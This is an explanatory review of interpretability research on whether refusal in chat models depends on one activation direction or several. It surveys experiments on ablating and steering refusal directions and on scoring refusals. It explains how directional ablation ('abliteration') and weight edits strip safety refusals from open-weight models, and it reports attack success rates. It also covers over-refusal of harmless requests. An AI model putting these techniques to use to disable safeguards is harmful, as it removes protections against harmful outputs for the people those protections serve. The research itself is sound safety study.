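# Is refusal low-rank? Removing one direction or several from a language model's safety behaviour

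## What does it mean to say that refusal has a rank?

A language model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow ordinary instructions and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help with fraud. This training can also make the model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because it publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot patch those copies later. Safety training in an open-weight model therefore has to withstand people who can edit the model itself. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso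 and colleagues, 2024) found that deleting a single direction from the internal activations largely stopped refusal in 13 open chat models. An editor can also make the deletion permanent by changing the weights, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at under five dollars for a model of 70 billion parameters. The edit is informally called "abliteration", and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) notes that many models edited this way now circulate publicly.

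Whether refusal depends on one direction or several matters both for defending models against such edits and for using the edits to test them. A defence that protects one direction is not enough if refusal can be removed through others. An auditor who deletes one direction and sees the model still refuse may certify it as robust when a slightly larger edit would stop it refusing. In linear algebra, the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it involves. Researchers debating refusal have borrowed the term, but they have not always used it to mean the same thing.

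### Directions in the residual stream

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts out representing the token alone. Each layer then uses it to compute an attention output, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network, and adds both to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The value of the vector at a given layer and token is an activation, written x below.

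An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length one. Much research on the internals of language models assumes that concepts correspond to such directions. The further an activation extends along a concept's arrow, the more strongly that concept is present. Arditi and colleagues list earlier work on directions for truth, humour, sentiment and topic. Intervening on the activations gives better evidence for such a direction than correlation alone. If adding a multiple of the direction to the activations (steering) changes the output in the expected way, the direction affects the model's behaviour.

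The usual way to estimate a refusal direction is the difference-in-means. One runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averages the activations within each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common, such as the chat format. What remains may include more than refusal, since harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in subject and vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". They call it a refusal direction because removing or adding it changes whether the model refuses.

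To remove it, one first scales r to length one, which gives r̂, and then applies a projection known as directional ablation:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The product r̂ᵀx is a single number, the extent of x along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the component of x along r̂, which the formula subtracts. The new activation has no component along r̂, and everything perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

For k directions, let V be a matrix whose k columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the rest. The projection becomes

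x′ = x − VVᵀx

and with k = 1 it reduces to the earlier formula. The columns have to be perpendicular because two overlapping directions share a component, and subtracting each in turn from the same x would take that component away twice. Any other orthonormal set with the same span gives exactly the same projection. A subspace edit therefore removes a space, and asking which three directions "really" make up a three-dimensional refusal subspace has no unique answer.

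The step from activations to weights is short. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream, it adds through some matrix W, which multiplies an internal vector h and writes out Wh. Projecting that output gives Wh − r̂r̂ᵀWh, and one can absorb the subtraction into the matrix once and for all:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

If no matrix writes anything along r̂, the sum of their outputs has no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues show that editing everything that writes to the residual stream is equivalent to ablating the direction while the model runs. Young points out that this equivalence fails in architectures that rescale a block's output after the matrix has produced it, because part of the deleted direction still reaches the residual stream.

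The subtracted term r̂(r̂ᵀW) is a column multiplied by a row. Each of its columns is a multiple of r̂, so its rank is one, which is why the edit is called a rank-one edit. With k directions, the subtracted term is VVᵀW. Its columns are combinations of the k columns of V, so its rank is at most k. This is small compared with the rank of the original matrix, which may be in the thousands. "Rank one" describes the change to each matrix separately, but the full edit changes many matrices and can alter every entry in them.

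### Four numbers under one name

A claim that refusal "has rank one" or "is multi-dimensional" can refer to any of four numbers.

The rank of refusal may refer to the number of dimensions needed to describe how a model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. Spectral measures such as stable rank give evidence about this number. The number describes what the model represents, but not how later layers use that representation. For example, a model could represent fraud and weapons along separate axes and still refuse both through a single mechanism.

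Other researchers count the directions that each affect refusal on their own. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, set two conditions for such a direction. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. If two directions qualify, mixtures of them may too, in which case there are infinitely many to count. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore look for a refusal cone, a set of directions closed under non-negative combinations in which every member controls refusal, and count the cone's dimensions.

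Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate controls. Transformer layers are nonlinear, so ablating one direction in an early layer can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears in later layers. Two directions are representationally independent only if ablating either one leaves the expression of the other unchanged. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) similarly describes geometrically distinct directions that act much like one shared control under steering.

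A third meaning is the smallest number of directions whose joint removal ends refusal. This number matters most for the security of open weights. It depends on which prompts are tested, how little remaining refusal counts as none, and how much damage to the rest of the model is tolerable. Papers do not always state these conditions. Without a limit on damage, the question is trivial, because deleting all d dimensions ends refusal by leaving the model unable to answer anything. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) includes such a limit by defining the refusal subspace as one whose removal suppresses refusal on harmful prompts while preserving ability on benign ones. It also requires each basis vector to steer the model by itself, a condition that depends on the choice of basis, whereas the projection that removes the subspace does not.

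The rank of a weight change describes the edit, not the model. If a rank-one projection ends refusal on some set of prompts, then one direction was enough for those prompts. But a successful rank-50 edit is no reason to think that refusal has 50 dimensions, because the edit may have changed more than was needed. An edit that weakens a direction also has the same rank as one that deletes it. Young, who compared low-rank directional edits with a higher-rank edit fitted to an objective, warns that the two differ in several ways besides rank, and that the comparison is between families of edits, not theories of refusal's geometry.

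### A toy model with two signals

Suppose the residual stream carries two orthogonal signals, a and b, both zero on harmless prompts. On one harmful prompt, a = 1.2 and b = 0.9.

Suppose a model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1, where a and b are its activations along two directions. If a is 1.2 and b is 0.9, the sum is 2.1 and the model refuses. Removing the first direction lowers the sum to 0.9, which is enough to stop the refusal, but removing only the second leaves 1.2, so the model still refuses.

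If the model instead refuses whenever either signal exceeds 0.5, deleting a leaves b at 0.9 and deleting b leaves a at 1.2, so both must be deleted to stop the refusal. The activations are the same as in the previous case, and only the rule that later layers apply to them has changed. An investigator therefore couldn't tell from these activations, however precisely measured, whether one deletion or two would be needed.

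An editor can delete a slanted direction instead of a or b, and the same is true in real experiments. The arrow to the point (1.2, 0.9) has length 1.5, so its unit direction is (0.8, 0.6). Deleting that one direction sets both signals to zero, under either rule. One direction is always enough for a single prompt, and two are needed only when harmful prompts differ from one another.

So we add a prompt that carries only the first signal, (1.2, 0), and another that carries only the second, (0, 0.9). The average of the three prompts is (0.8, 0.6), and the difference-in-means gives the same slanted direction as before. Deleting it from the third prompt leaves roughly (−0.43, 0.58). Since b is still above 0.5, the model refuses this one prompt of the three under the either-signal rule.

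Choosing a different direction does not help. Let the deleted direction be (c, s), with c² + s² = 1. After the deletion, the prompt with only the first signal has a = 1.2s², and the prompt with only the second has b = 0.9c². Bringing both down to 0.5 requires s² to be at most 0.417 and c² at most 0.556. These limits add up to only 0.97, but s² and c² must add up to 1, so no single direction works for all three prompts. Under the sum rule, deleting a is still enough, because the third prompt, at 0.9, did not trigger refusal even before the deletion. The harmful activations span two dimensions under both rules, but preventing refusal requires removing only one dimension under the first rule and two under the second. An investigator who had tested only the original prompt would have reported one dimension in both cases.

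### How researchers score refusal

All of this assumes that we can tell when a model has refused. Winninger calls measurement the main problem with his study, and asks how to grade a reply that explains how to make a bomb but names soap as the main ingredient.

The scoring method that takes the least compute is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Some versions search only the opening of the reply, and others search all of it. The main alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the prompt and reply and classifies whether the reply refuses, or whether it gives harmful content. Researchers use these classifications to compute an attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that received harmful content.

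Residual refusal and attack success need not add up to 100%, because a reply that wanders off the subject, repeats the question or turns into nonsense is neither a refusal in the ordinary sense nor a harmful answer. In Young's main comparison of edited models, one judge found refusal in about 32% of replies to harmful prompts. A different judge classed three quarters of the remaining replies as harmful, which puts attack success near 51%, not 68%. For this reason, Arditi and colleagues report both a keyword-based refusal score and a judge-based safety score. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests, by contrast counts a reply as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even after an apology. It counts everything else as refusal, including nonsense.

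Several groups have checked scorers against human ratings. For *JailbreakBench* (2024), three experts labelled replies to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get round refusal), and the researchers added harmless examples to see which scorers raised false alarms. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) each report a smaller check on 100 replies. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares its main judge with the consensus of two raters. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judging methods on the same human-labelled replies.

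Some of these sources report plain agreement and others report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The correction matters because about 70% of the replies labelled for *SORRY-Bench* were refusals, so a scorer that always answered "refusal" would agree with people about 70% of the time but have a κ of 0.

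| Source | Labelled replies | Keyword matching | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakBench* | 300 | 56% | 72% to 91% |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 100 | 62% | 92% (GPT-4) |
| *SORRY-Bench* | 4,400 | κ 0.37 | κ 0.79 (GPT-4o), 0.81 to 0.84 (fine-tuned language models) |
| *You Shouldn't Have Asked* | 100 | – | 95%, κ 0.86 |
| *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | 97 | – | 95%, κ 0.90 (main judge) |
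| Mu | 400 | – | 92% (best of six) |

Good judges clearly beat keyword matching, but judges vary widely. Llama Guard 2, which Arditi and colleagues used for their safety score, agreed with the experts of *JailbreakBench* on 88% of replies but reached a κ of only 0.39 in *SORRY-Bench*. It detects harmful content, which is not quite the same as a fulfilled request. Most scorers find it harder to judge replies that contain no plain refusal. On a second set of replies that excluded all refusals, Mu found that more than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench judge were not successes by human standards.

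Keyword matching mostly errs by counting failed attacks as successful. In *JailbreakBench*, it marked as successful attacks 64% of the replies that people had judged safe. If a model warns against a dangerous act without using one of the listed phrases, the keyword scorer counts the reply as compliance. On edited models the error can also go the other way. When Young searched whole replies for refusal phrases, keyword matching gave a refusal rate about 8 points higher than the judge's, because edited models often give the answer and add a disclaimer late in the text. Agreement between keywords and judge fell from κ 0.73 on the original models to 0.39 on the edited ones. Young had no human labels, so these figures show that the scorers disagreed but not which was right.

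Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found far larger gaps. On one edited model, the attack success rate was 88% when measured by matching refusal phrases at the start of the reply, but 12% when measured by a judge model asked a plain yes-or-no question. The true rate may well be between the two, since the yes-or-no judge missed many real answers on human-labelled replies. Davis and colleagues also report that swapping the judge model moved the success rate of one prompt-based attack from 6% to 88%. That comparison needs care because the judge also guided the attack, so the two rates come from different replies.

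*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most negative assessment of judges. It compared four of them with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy close to chance. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the replies that judge had scored as safe, where the researchers expected people to agree with it most of the time. The result therefore describes performance on harder cases and is not comparable with the percentages in the table. Hard cases are common after an edit, though, because a model can stop giving stock apologies without starting to give useful answers. If deleting three directions appears to leave refusal ten percentage points lower than deleting one, a change of scorer could plausibly account for the whole difference.

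Even a perfect refusal detector would leave open whether the answers are any good. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that a score should cover willingness and capability together, since the absence of a refusal does not mean that the reply contains useful information. Judging the quality of a harmful answer takes expertise that neither most raters nor most judge models have. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then broke the refusal with eight methods and compared accuracy with that of the original model:

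jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second figure includes only questions that the model answered. A model that scored 90% originally and 45% afterwards would have a tax of 50%. Some methods caused almost no loss of accuracy, while others that were about as good at ending refusal removed up to 92% of the original accuracy. Most of the eight methods change the prompt and none deletes a direction, so other experiments are needed to measure the tax for directional edits.

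## What shows that one direction can control refusal?

The claim that a single direction controls refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, drawn from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran two tests on each model's difference-in-means direction.

In the removal test, the researchers gave 100 harmful requests to each model as released, and then to the same model with the direction ablated at every layer and every token. The original models refused nearly all of them. With the direction ablated, refusals fell sharply and many replies contained harmful content. In the addition test, the researchers added the direction to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that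 yoga could be dangerous.

### Necessary and sufficient

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". The removal test checks whether it is necessary, meaning that the model stops refusing without it. The addition test checks whether it is sufficient, meaning that adding it makes the model refuse even when nothing in the prompt calls for a refusal.

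Passing both tests is better evidence that a direction can control refusal than passing one, because a direction can pass one and fail the other. In the earlier toy model, either of two signals can trigger refusal, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If the model refused only when both signals were high, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" have weaker meanings here than in logic. The direction was shown to be necessary only for the prompts tested, and some refusals survived its removal. Ablation also removes part of every direction that overlaps with the deleted one, so the model may have been relying on a neighbouring direction. Adding the direction can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, so the resulting refusals may arise differently from ordinary ones.

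### Llama 2 and the system prompt

Arditi and colleagues also made the edit permanent in six of the models and tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for jailbreaks. The benchmark's rules call for each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message. The researchers repeated the test without it. These are the attack success rates:

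| Model | Original, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The last column matters most for security, since anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt. The middle column is harder to reconcile with the idea that one direction controls refusal. The edited Llama 2 models could no longer write the direction to the residual stream, yet they seldom gave a harmful answer when given a short system prompt. Not every failed attack is a refusal, but the gap between the two columns is too large to ignore, and these models can probably refuse without the deleted direction.

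Arditi and colleagues tested whether the difference between Llama 2 and Qwen comes from their default prompts, since Llama 2's tells the model at length to avoid harmful content and Qwen's only tells it to be helpful. When they gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B and 14B, attack success stayed at 75.5% and 78.0%. They then tried 12 system prompts on the two 7B models. Attack success averaged 30.0% for Llama 2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% for Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The wording of the prompt therefore matters much more for Llama 2 than for Qwen, and the researchers leave the reason open.

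In newer models, removing one direction may suppress refusal even with an added instruction to decline harmful requests. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on harmful requests with and without such an instruction. Removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in both conditions.

### An existence proof

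Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction. They computed many candidate directions for each model and kept the one that did best on smaller versions of the same two tests. They ran the final tests on different prompts, so the result is not circular. But choosing the best candidate doesn't show how many of the others would have done nearly as well.

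They also say that their method relies on heuristics and is probably not optimal. Refusals that remain after an edit may come from a second dimension of refusal, or the estimated direction may be slightly wrong and leave part of the true one in place.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. One way to find out is to convert it into a score for each word in the model's vocabulary, as the model does with its final activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) did this for three small models and found that the top words were ones that open a refusal, such as "Regret" and "Alas" in Gemma. This suggests that the direction represents starting a reply in a certain way. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) got no intelligible words from the difference-in-means direction in Llama-3.2-3B until they traced its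 effect through individual attention heads. The words that then appeared concerned both harm and refusal. What is called the refusal direction may well represent somewhat different things in different models.

### Replications and two contrary cases

An edit could lower refusal just by disturbing the model, so a good replication also ablates or adds a random direction for comparison. Leung (2026) ran this control on a model with 1.5 billion parameters in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*. Ablating the refusal direction lowered refusal of harmful requests, but a random direction of matched size did not.

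*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) also varies how much of the refusal direction is added or subtracted. In eight models, inserting text at the end of a prompt had raised the refusal rate, and subtracting the model's own refusal direction undid between 41% and 92% of that rise. Adding the direction to the original prompts raised refusal. Halving the amount added or subtracted made the effect smaller. Subtracting the refusal direction changed refusal by 0.09 to 0.28, while random directions of the same length, perpendicular to it, changed refusal by at most 0.02, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effect.

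Two personal write-ups report that removing one direction did not disable refusal in small Llama models. In *Refusal Representation in LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct*, removing any single direction only weakened refusal. *Refusal Structure Across Models* reports a similar result for Llama-3.2-3B, where compliance peaked at around 15%. Both write-ups suggest that refusal in these models is spread over several dimensions.

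The 3B result is hard to reconcile with that of Cheng and colleagues, who reached an attack success rate of 85% on the same model with one difference-in-means direction. They subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, whereas the write-up deleted it, and the prompts and scoring may also have differed. Subtraction is the more forceful intervention because it can push an activation past zero, which deletion never does. Still, their result makes the 3B model a poor example of refusal that one direction cannot control. The 1B model remains a possible example.

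### Many layers, few coordinates

Some results that seem to be about the number of directions are about other properties, such as redundancy across layers. A later replication on Llama-3.1-8B compared three edits on 100 harmful prompts. The first deleted the direction from the best-performing layer at all 32 layers, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The second deleted each layer's own difference-in-means direction from that layer. The third did the same at every layer except the best-performing one. Attack success, scored by keywords, was 97%, 97% and 98%, so no single layer was necessary.

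The success rates of all three edits were too close to 100% to show which was strongest. A finer score, based on how likely the model was to open with a refusal, fell to −3.67 under the first edit and only to about −1 under the other two. By this score, using one direction everywhere suppressed refusal more than using 32 directions, each fitted to its own layer. Skipping a layer is a milder test than it sounds, because the next layer's edit can still remove whatever the skipped layer wrote to the residual stream.

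Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, examined which parts of a model write the direction. In four models, they removed it from the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward blocks before they reached the residual stream. Removing the direction from 28% to 48% of the blocks below a chosen layer gave 88% to 101% of the attack success of the usual intervention. Removing it from only the remaining blocks did almost nothing in Gemma2-2B and Phi4-Mini, but still produced about a third of the effect in Qwen3-4B, apparently because that model has spare blocks that write the same direction.

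Any number of blocks may write along the same direction, and a single block can write along several perpendicular ones. Redundancy makes refusal harder to remove by disabling one part of the network, but it doesn't protect against an edit that deletes the shared direction from every part.

The direction in Llama-3.2-3B is sparse if only a few of its 3,072 coordinates matter. We cannot infer how many directions control refusal from the number of coordinates that matter, because a single direction can use any number of them. For example, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are each a single direction, although the first uses one coordinate and the second uses four.

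Cheng and colleagues found that very few coordinates can be enough. When they set all but nine of the 3,072 coordinates to zero on Llama-3.2-3B, attack success on a separate set of harmful prompts dropped by only about 5%. Those nine were carefully chosen, but dropping up to 40% of the coordinates at random also had little effect, which suggests that the signal has many partial copies.

Siu and colleagues also call the direction sparse, but on weaker evidence. They kept only the largest coordinates, a little over half of the total, and retained 86% to 99% of the effect. These coordinates held about 95% of the direction's squared length. The largest 55% would hold that much if the coordinates followed a bell curve, so the result is little evidence of sparsity. As a control, they rotated the direction at random before choosing the coordinates, and the effect almost vanished. But a randomly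 rotated refusal direction is a random direction, and removing one of those would do little even with every coordinate kept.

### Does "one is enough" mean "only one"?

The evidence for the one-direction view is strong. The two tests gave broadly the same result in models from five families, and random directions did not reproduce it. The edited models' benchmark scores mostly stayed close to the originals, so the edit is unlikely to work by damaging the model's general abilities.

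Evidence also comes from an attack that does not edit the model. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a person, that makes a model comply when a user appends it to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with such a suffix. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen on harmless requests, whereas a random suffix of the same length left it high. The attention heads that wrote most strongly to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was one suffix on one model, but it seems to have suppressed the same direction even though nobody designed it to.

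Wang and colleagues tested the view most directly by comparing how well one, two, three and five directions controlled refusal in two models. They call refusal one-dimensionally steerable if a single direction can reliably induce and suppress it and further directions add little. A reply counted as a success only if it was also coherent. Ordinary safety refusal met the definition, but refusal that a prompt explicitly orders, even for harmless questions, did not. However, one direction nearly ended refusal on the 50 test prompts, which left little for a second to improve.

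In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues built their directions in three ways. The directions were distinct, but all three methods gave reliable control on Qwen2.5-3B, so finding one direction that can control refusal does not show that it is the only one.

Under the sum rule, the toy model refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1. Suppose a harmful prompt has a = 0.8 and b = 0.7. Deleting a leaves 0.7 and deleting b leaves 0.8, so either deletion ends the refusal. Adding 1.1 of either signal to a harmless prompt that has neither causes a refusal. The two directions are perpendicular, and each passes both tests. Any mixture of them in positive proportions also passes, so the set forms a simple refusal cone. A researcher who found only a could correctly report that a single direction was necessary and sufficient on these prompts.

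But this model responds only to the sum a + b, and that sum is a measurement along one direction. So finding several directions that control refusal doesn't refute the one-direction view either. Cheng and colleagues have evidence that something similar happens in real models. They obtained three steering vectors for each of two models, one by difference-in-means and two by training. The vectors were roughly 65 to 84 degrees apart, but they acted through largely the same connections inside the model, and the connections identified with one vector carried most of the effect of the others.

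## Do different kinds of refusal use different directions?

The evidence so far comes from harmful prompts. Chat models also decline requests that need an ability the model lacks, leave out essential information, or look dangerous but are harmless. If every refusal depends on the same direction, researchers should be able to estimate that direction from any kind of refused prompt.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. They assembled 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that ask for something the model cannot do, such as transcribing a recording, or that treat it as a person. Two contain requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer.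 The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. For each set, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones.

### How far apart are the directions?

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On Gemma, typical similarities between the 11 directions were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. The highest was 0.92, between hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and the XSTest set. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, because directions estimated from fresh prompts of the same category had similarities above 0.95. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy (including XSTest) and one for missing abilities and missing information.

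A similarity of 0.5 between two directions may come from the way they were built rather than from a shared component. Ten of the 11 directions run from the average of the same pool of benign prompts to the average of a refused set. Two refused sets could be as different from each other as each is from the benign prompts and still produce directions with a similarity of 0.5. The three averages would then form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the benign corner to the other two would meet at 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5. Interventions are needed to test whether the overlap affects the model's behaviour.

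### Steering works with almost any of them

Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction on 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 benign, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each kind. Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. Ten of the directions had a similar effect on Llama and Qwen, but the direction from incomplete requests made Llama refuse only 65% to 70% of prompts and had no clear effect on Qwen.

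Once a model refuses nearly everything, all directions are bound to look alike. At an intermediate strength on Gemma, over-refusal ranged from 47% to 100% depending on the direction, while refusal of harmful prompts was at least 94% for all of them. But the directions differed mostly in how much steering they needed. The direction from incomplete requests gave about the same balance of refusal and over-refusal as other non-safety directions did at half the strength. This supports the researchers' description of a single shared control.

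The direction did affect how the model refused. Researchers asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. When they steered it along the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When they used the direction from incomplete requests, it said that it did not understand. The effect was weaker in the other models. With the "treated as a person" direction, all 25 Gemma replies that the researchers classified were refusals that cited the model's own limits, but Llama and Qwen still cited safety most often.

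### Ablation does not

The researchers then ablated a single direction estimated from safety prompts. Gemma had originally refused every prompt in the test. Afterwards it still refused at most 15% of the prompts in any safety or content-policy set, but much more in the other categories:

| Share still refused after ablating the safety direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
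| Needs an ability the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Ambiguous | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |

Only the Gemma column is a before-and-after comparison, because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused and used the same ones for all three models. Even on Gemma, ablating the safety direction ended more than half of the non-safety refusals. Some of the remaining refusals may not come from a refusal mechanism at all. If a user asks for a summary of a text but forgets to attach it, no edit to the model can supply the text, and the model is right to ask for it. The experiments' classifier tended to count such replies as refusals, while human raters were divided.

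One possible reason steering can look one-dimensional when ablation does not is that there is a single true refusal direction and all 11 estimates of it are poor. Poor estimates can work well for steering but poorly for ablation. Suppose an estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true direction. Steering along the estimate moves the activation along the true direction by half the intended amount, and doubling the steering strength makes up for that. Ablation has no strength setting to adjust. If an activation points along the true direction, ablating the estimate removes only 25% of its component in that direction (the squared cosine).

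The other possibility is the toy model's either-signal rule, under which adding one signal causes refusal but removing one may not stop the model from refusing.

A single well-estimated direction should end every kind of refusal if there is one true direction, but not if there are several triggers. Joad and colleagues tested many directions on prompts from all 11 sets, and their detailed results support both explanations to some extent. On Gemma, the hate-speech direction ended fewer than 1% of safety and content-policy refusals, although it was estimated from prompts in that group. Another direction estimated from safety prompts ended 96% of them, so the first was a poor estimate. But even the best single direction, which ended 97% of Gemma's safety and content-policy refusals, ended only 41% of the others. On Qwen-7B, the best direction ended 97% of safety and content-policy refusals and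 81% of the others. Gemma therefore seems to have more than one trigger, while in Qwen-7B one direction accounts for most refusals of every kind.

In the paper's detailed results, directions mixed evenly from all 11 sets ended 27% to 46% of refusals on average. The paper's summary gives 70% to 87% for a direction mixed from all the sets, but those figures match directions built in other ways.

### Shared features and specialised ones

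Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out what the 11 directions have in common. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature has its own direction and, ideally, a recognisable meaning. They ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Steering along the average of the top ten features from a set broadly reproduced the earlier steering results on Gemma and Llama, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect.

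They describe a core of features shared by all 11 sets and a tail of features specific to a style or domain. The shared features respond to harmful requests and disinformation, among other things, while the specialised ones respond to things like harassment or requests for media that the model cannot handle. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of largely the same features, which would explain why steering along any of these directions has a similar effect.

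The size of the core is uncertain. The paper reports that nearly 900 of the top 1,000 features in Gemma are common to all 11 sets, but this is impossible because, by its own counts, some pairs of sets share fewer than 800. A list of 1,000 is also very long, since the researchers found that steering with more than about ten features added noise. The features also don't have fixed meanings. A language model that labelled them from examples described one feature as "missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and as "Malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts. The sets do overlap, but it is not yet clear how much of the overlap concerns refusal.

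### Over-refusal

This study's "over-refusal" direction appears to come from XSTest's unsafe prompts, not from safe prompts that the model wrongly refused, so it is weak evidence about over-refusal. A separate check on Gemma is more informative. Joad and colleagues compared refused with answered prompts, once among harmful prompts only and once among harmless prompts only. Although both comparisons isolate refusal from the harmful or harmless label, the resulting directions had a similarity of only about 0.25. The comparisons share no group of prompts, so the triangle effect does not apply.

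*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studies harmless tasks applied to sensitive text, such as classifying the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In Llama-3.1-8B, activations clustered mainly by task, and wrongly refused prompts (over-refusals) lay inside the cluster for their own task rather than with the refused harmful prompts. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the variance in the data each explains. Over-refusals needed more components than refusals of harmful prompts to reach 80% of the variance.

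This count measures how varied the refused prompts are, not how many directions control their refusal. If translation and sentiment prompts form separate clusters, the difference between the tasks adds variance whether or not it affects refusal. The sample was also small, with 48 over-refusals from two tasks.

A second measure comes closer to the question. Maskey and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction for each task and asked how much of the whole set the best single direction could capture:

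| Model | Harmful-prompt refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

The gap is large only on Llama, as the researchers acknowledge, and ablation showed considerable overlap even there. Removing the direction for harmful-prompt refusal lowered that kind of refusal from 65% to 20%, but it also lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%. An intervention fitted to each task ended over-refusal and left harmful-prompt refusal at 30%. These results give developers who want to reduce over-refusal a reason to avoid deleting the general refusal direction, but they do not establish that over-refusal has its own mechanism.

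### Recognising harm and refusing

The difference-in-means direction may represent harm as well as refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two by studying harmful prompts that a model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. They examined activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn. The activations for answered harmful prompts were closer to those for other harmful prompts at the first position, but closer to those for other answered prompts at the second.

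Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and report a similarity of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) gives a similar figure, 0.16, for the reasoning model GPT-OSS. In Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* (2026) finds that the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

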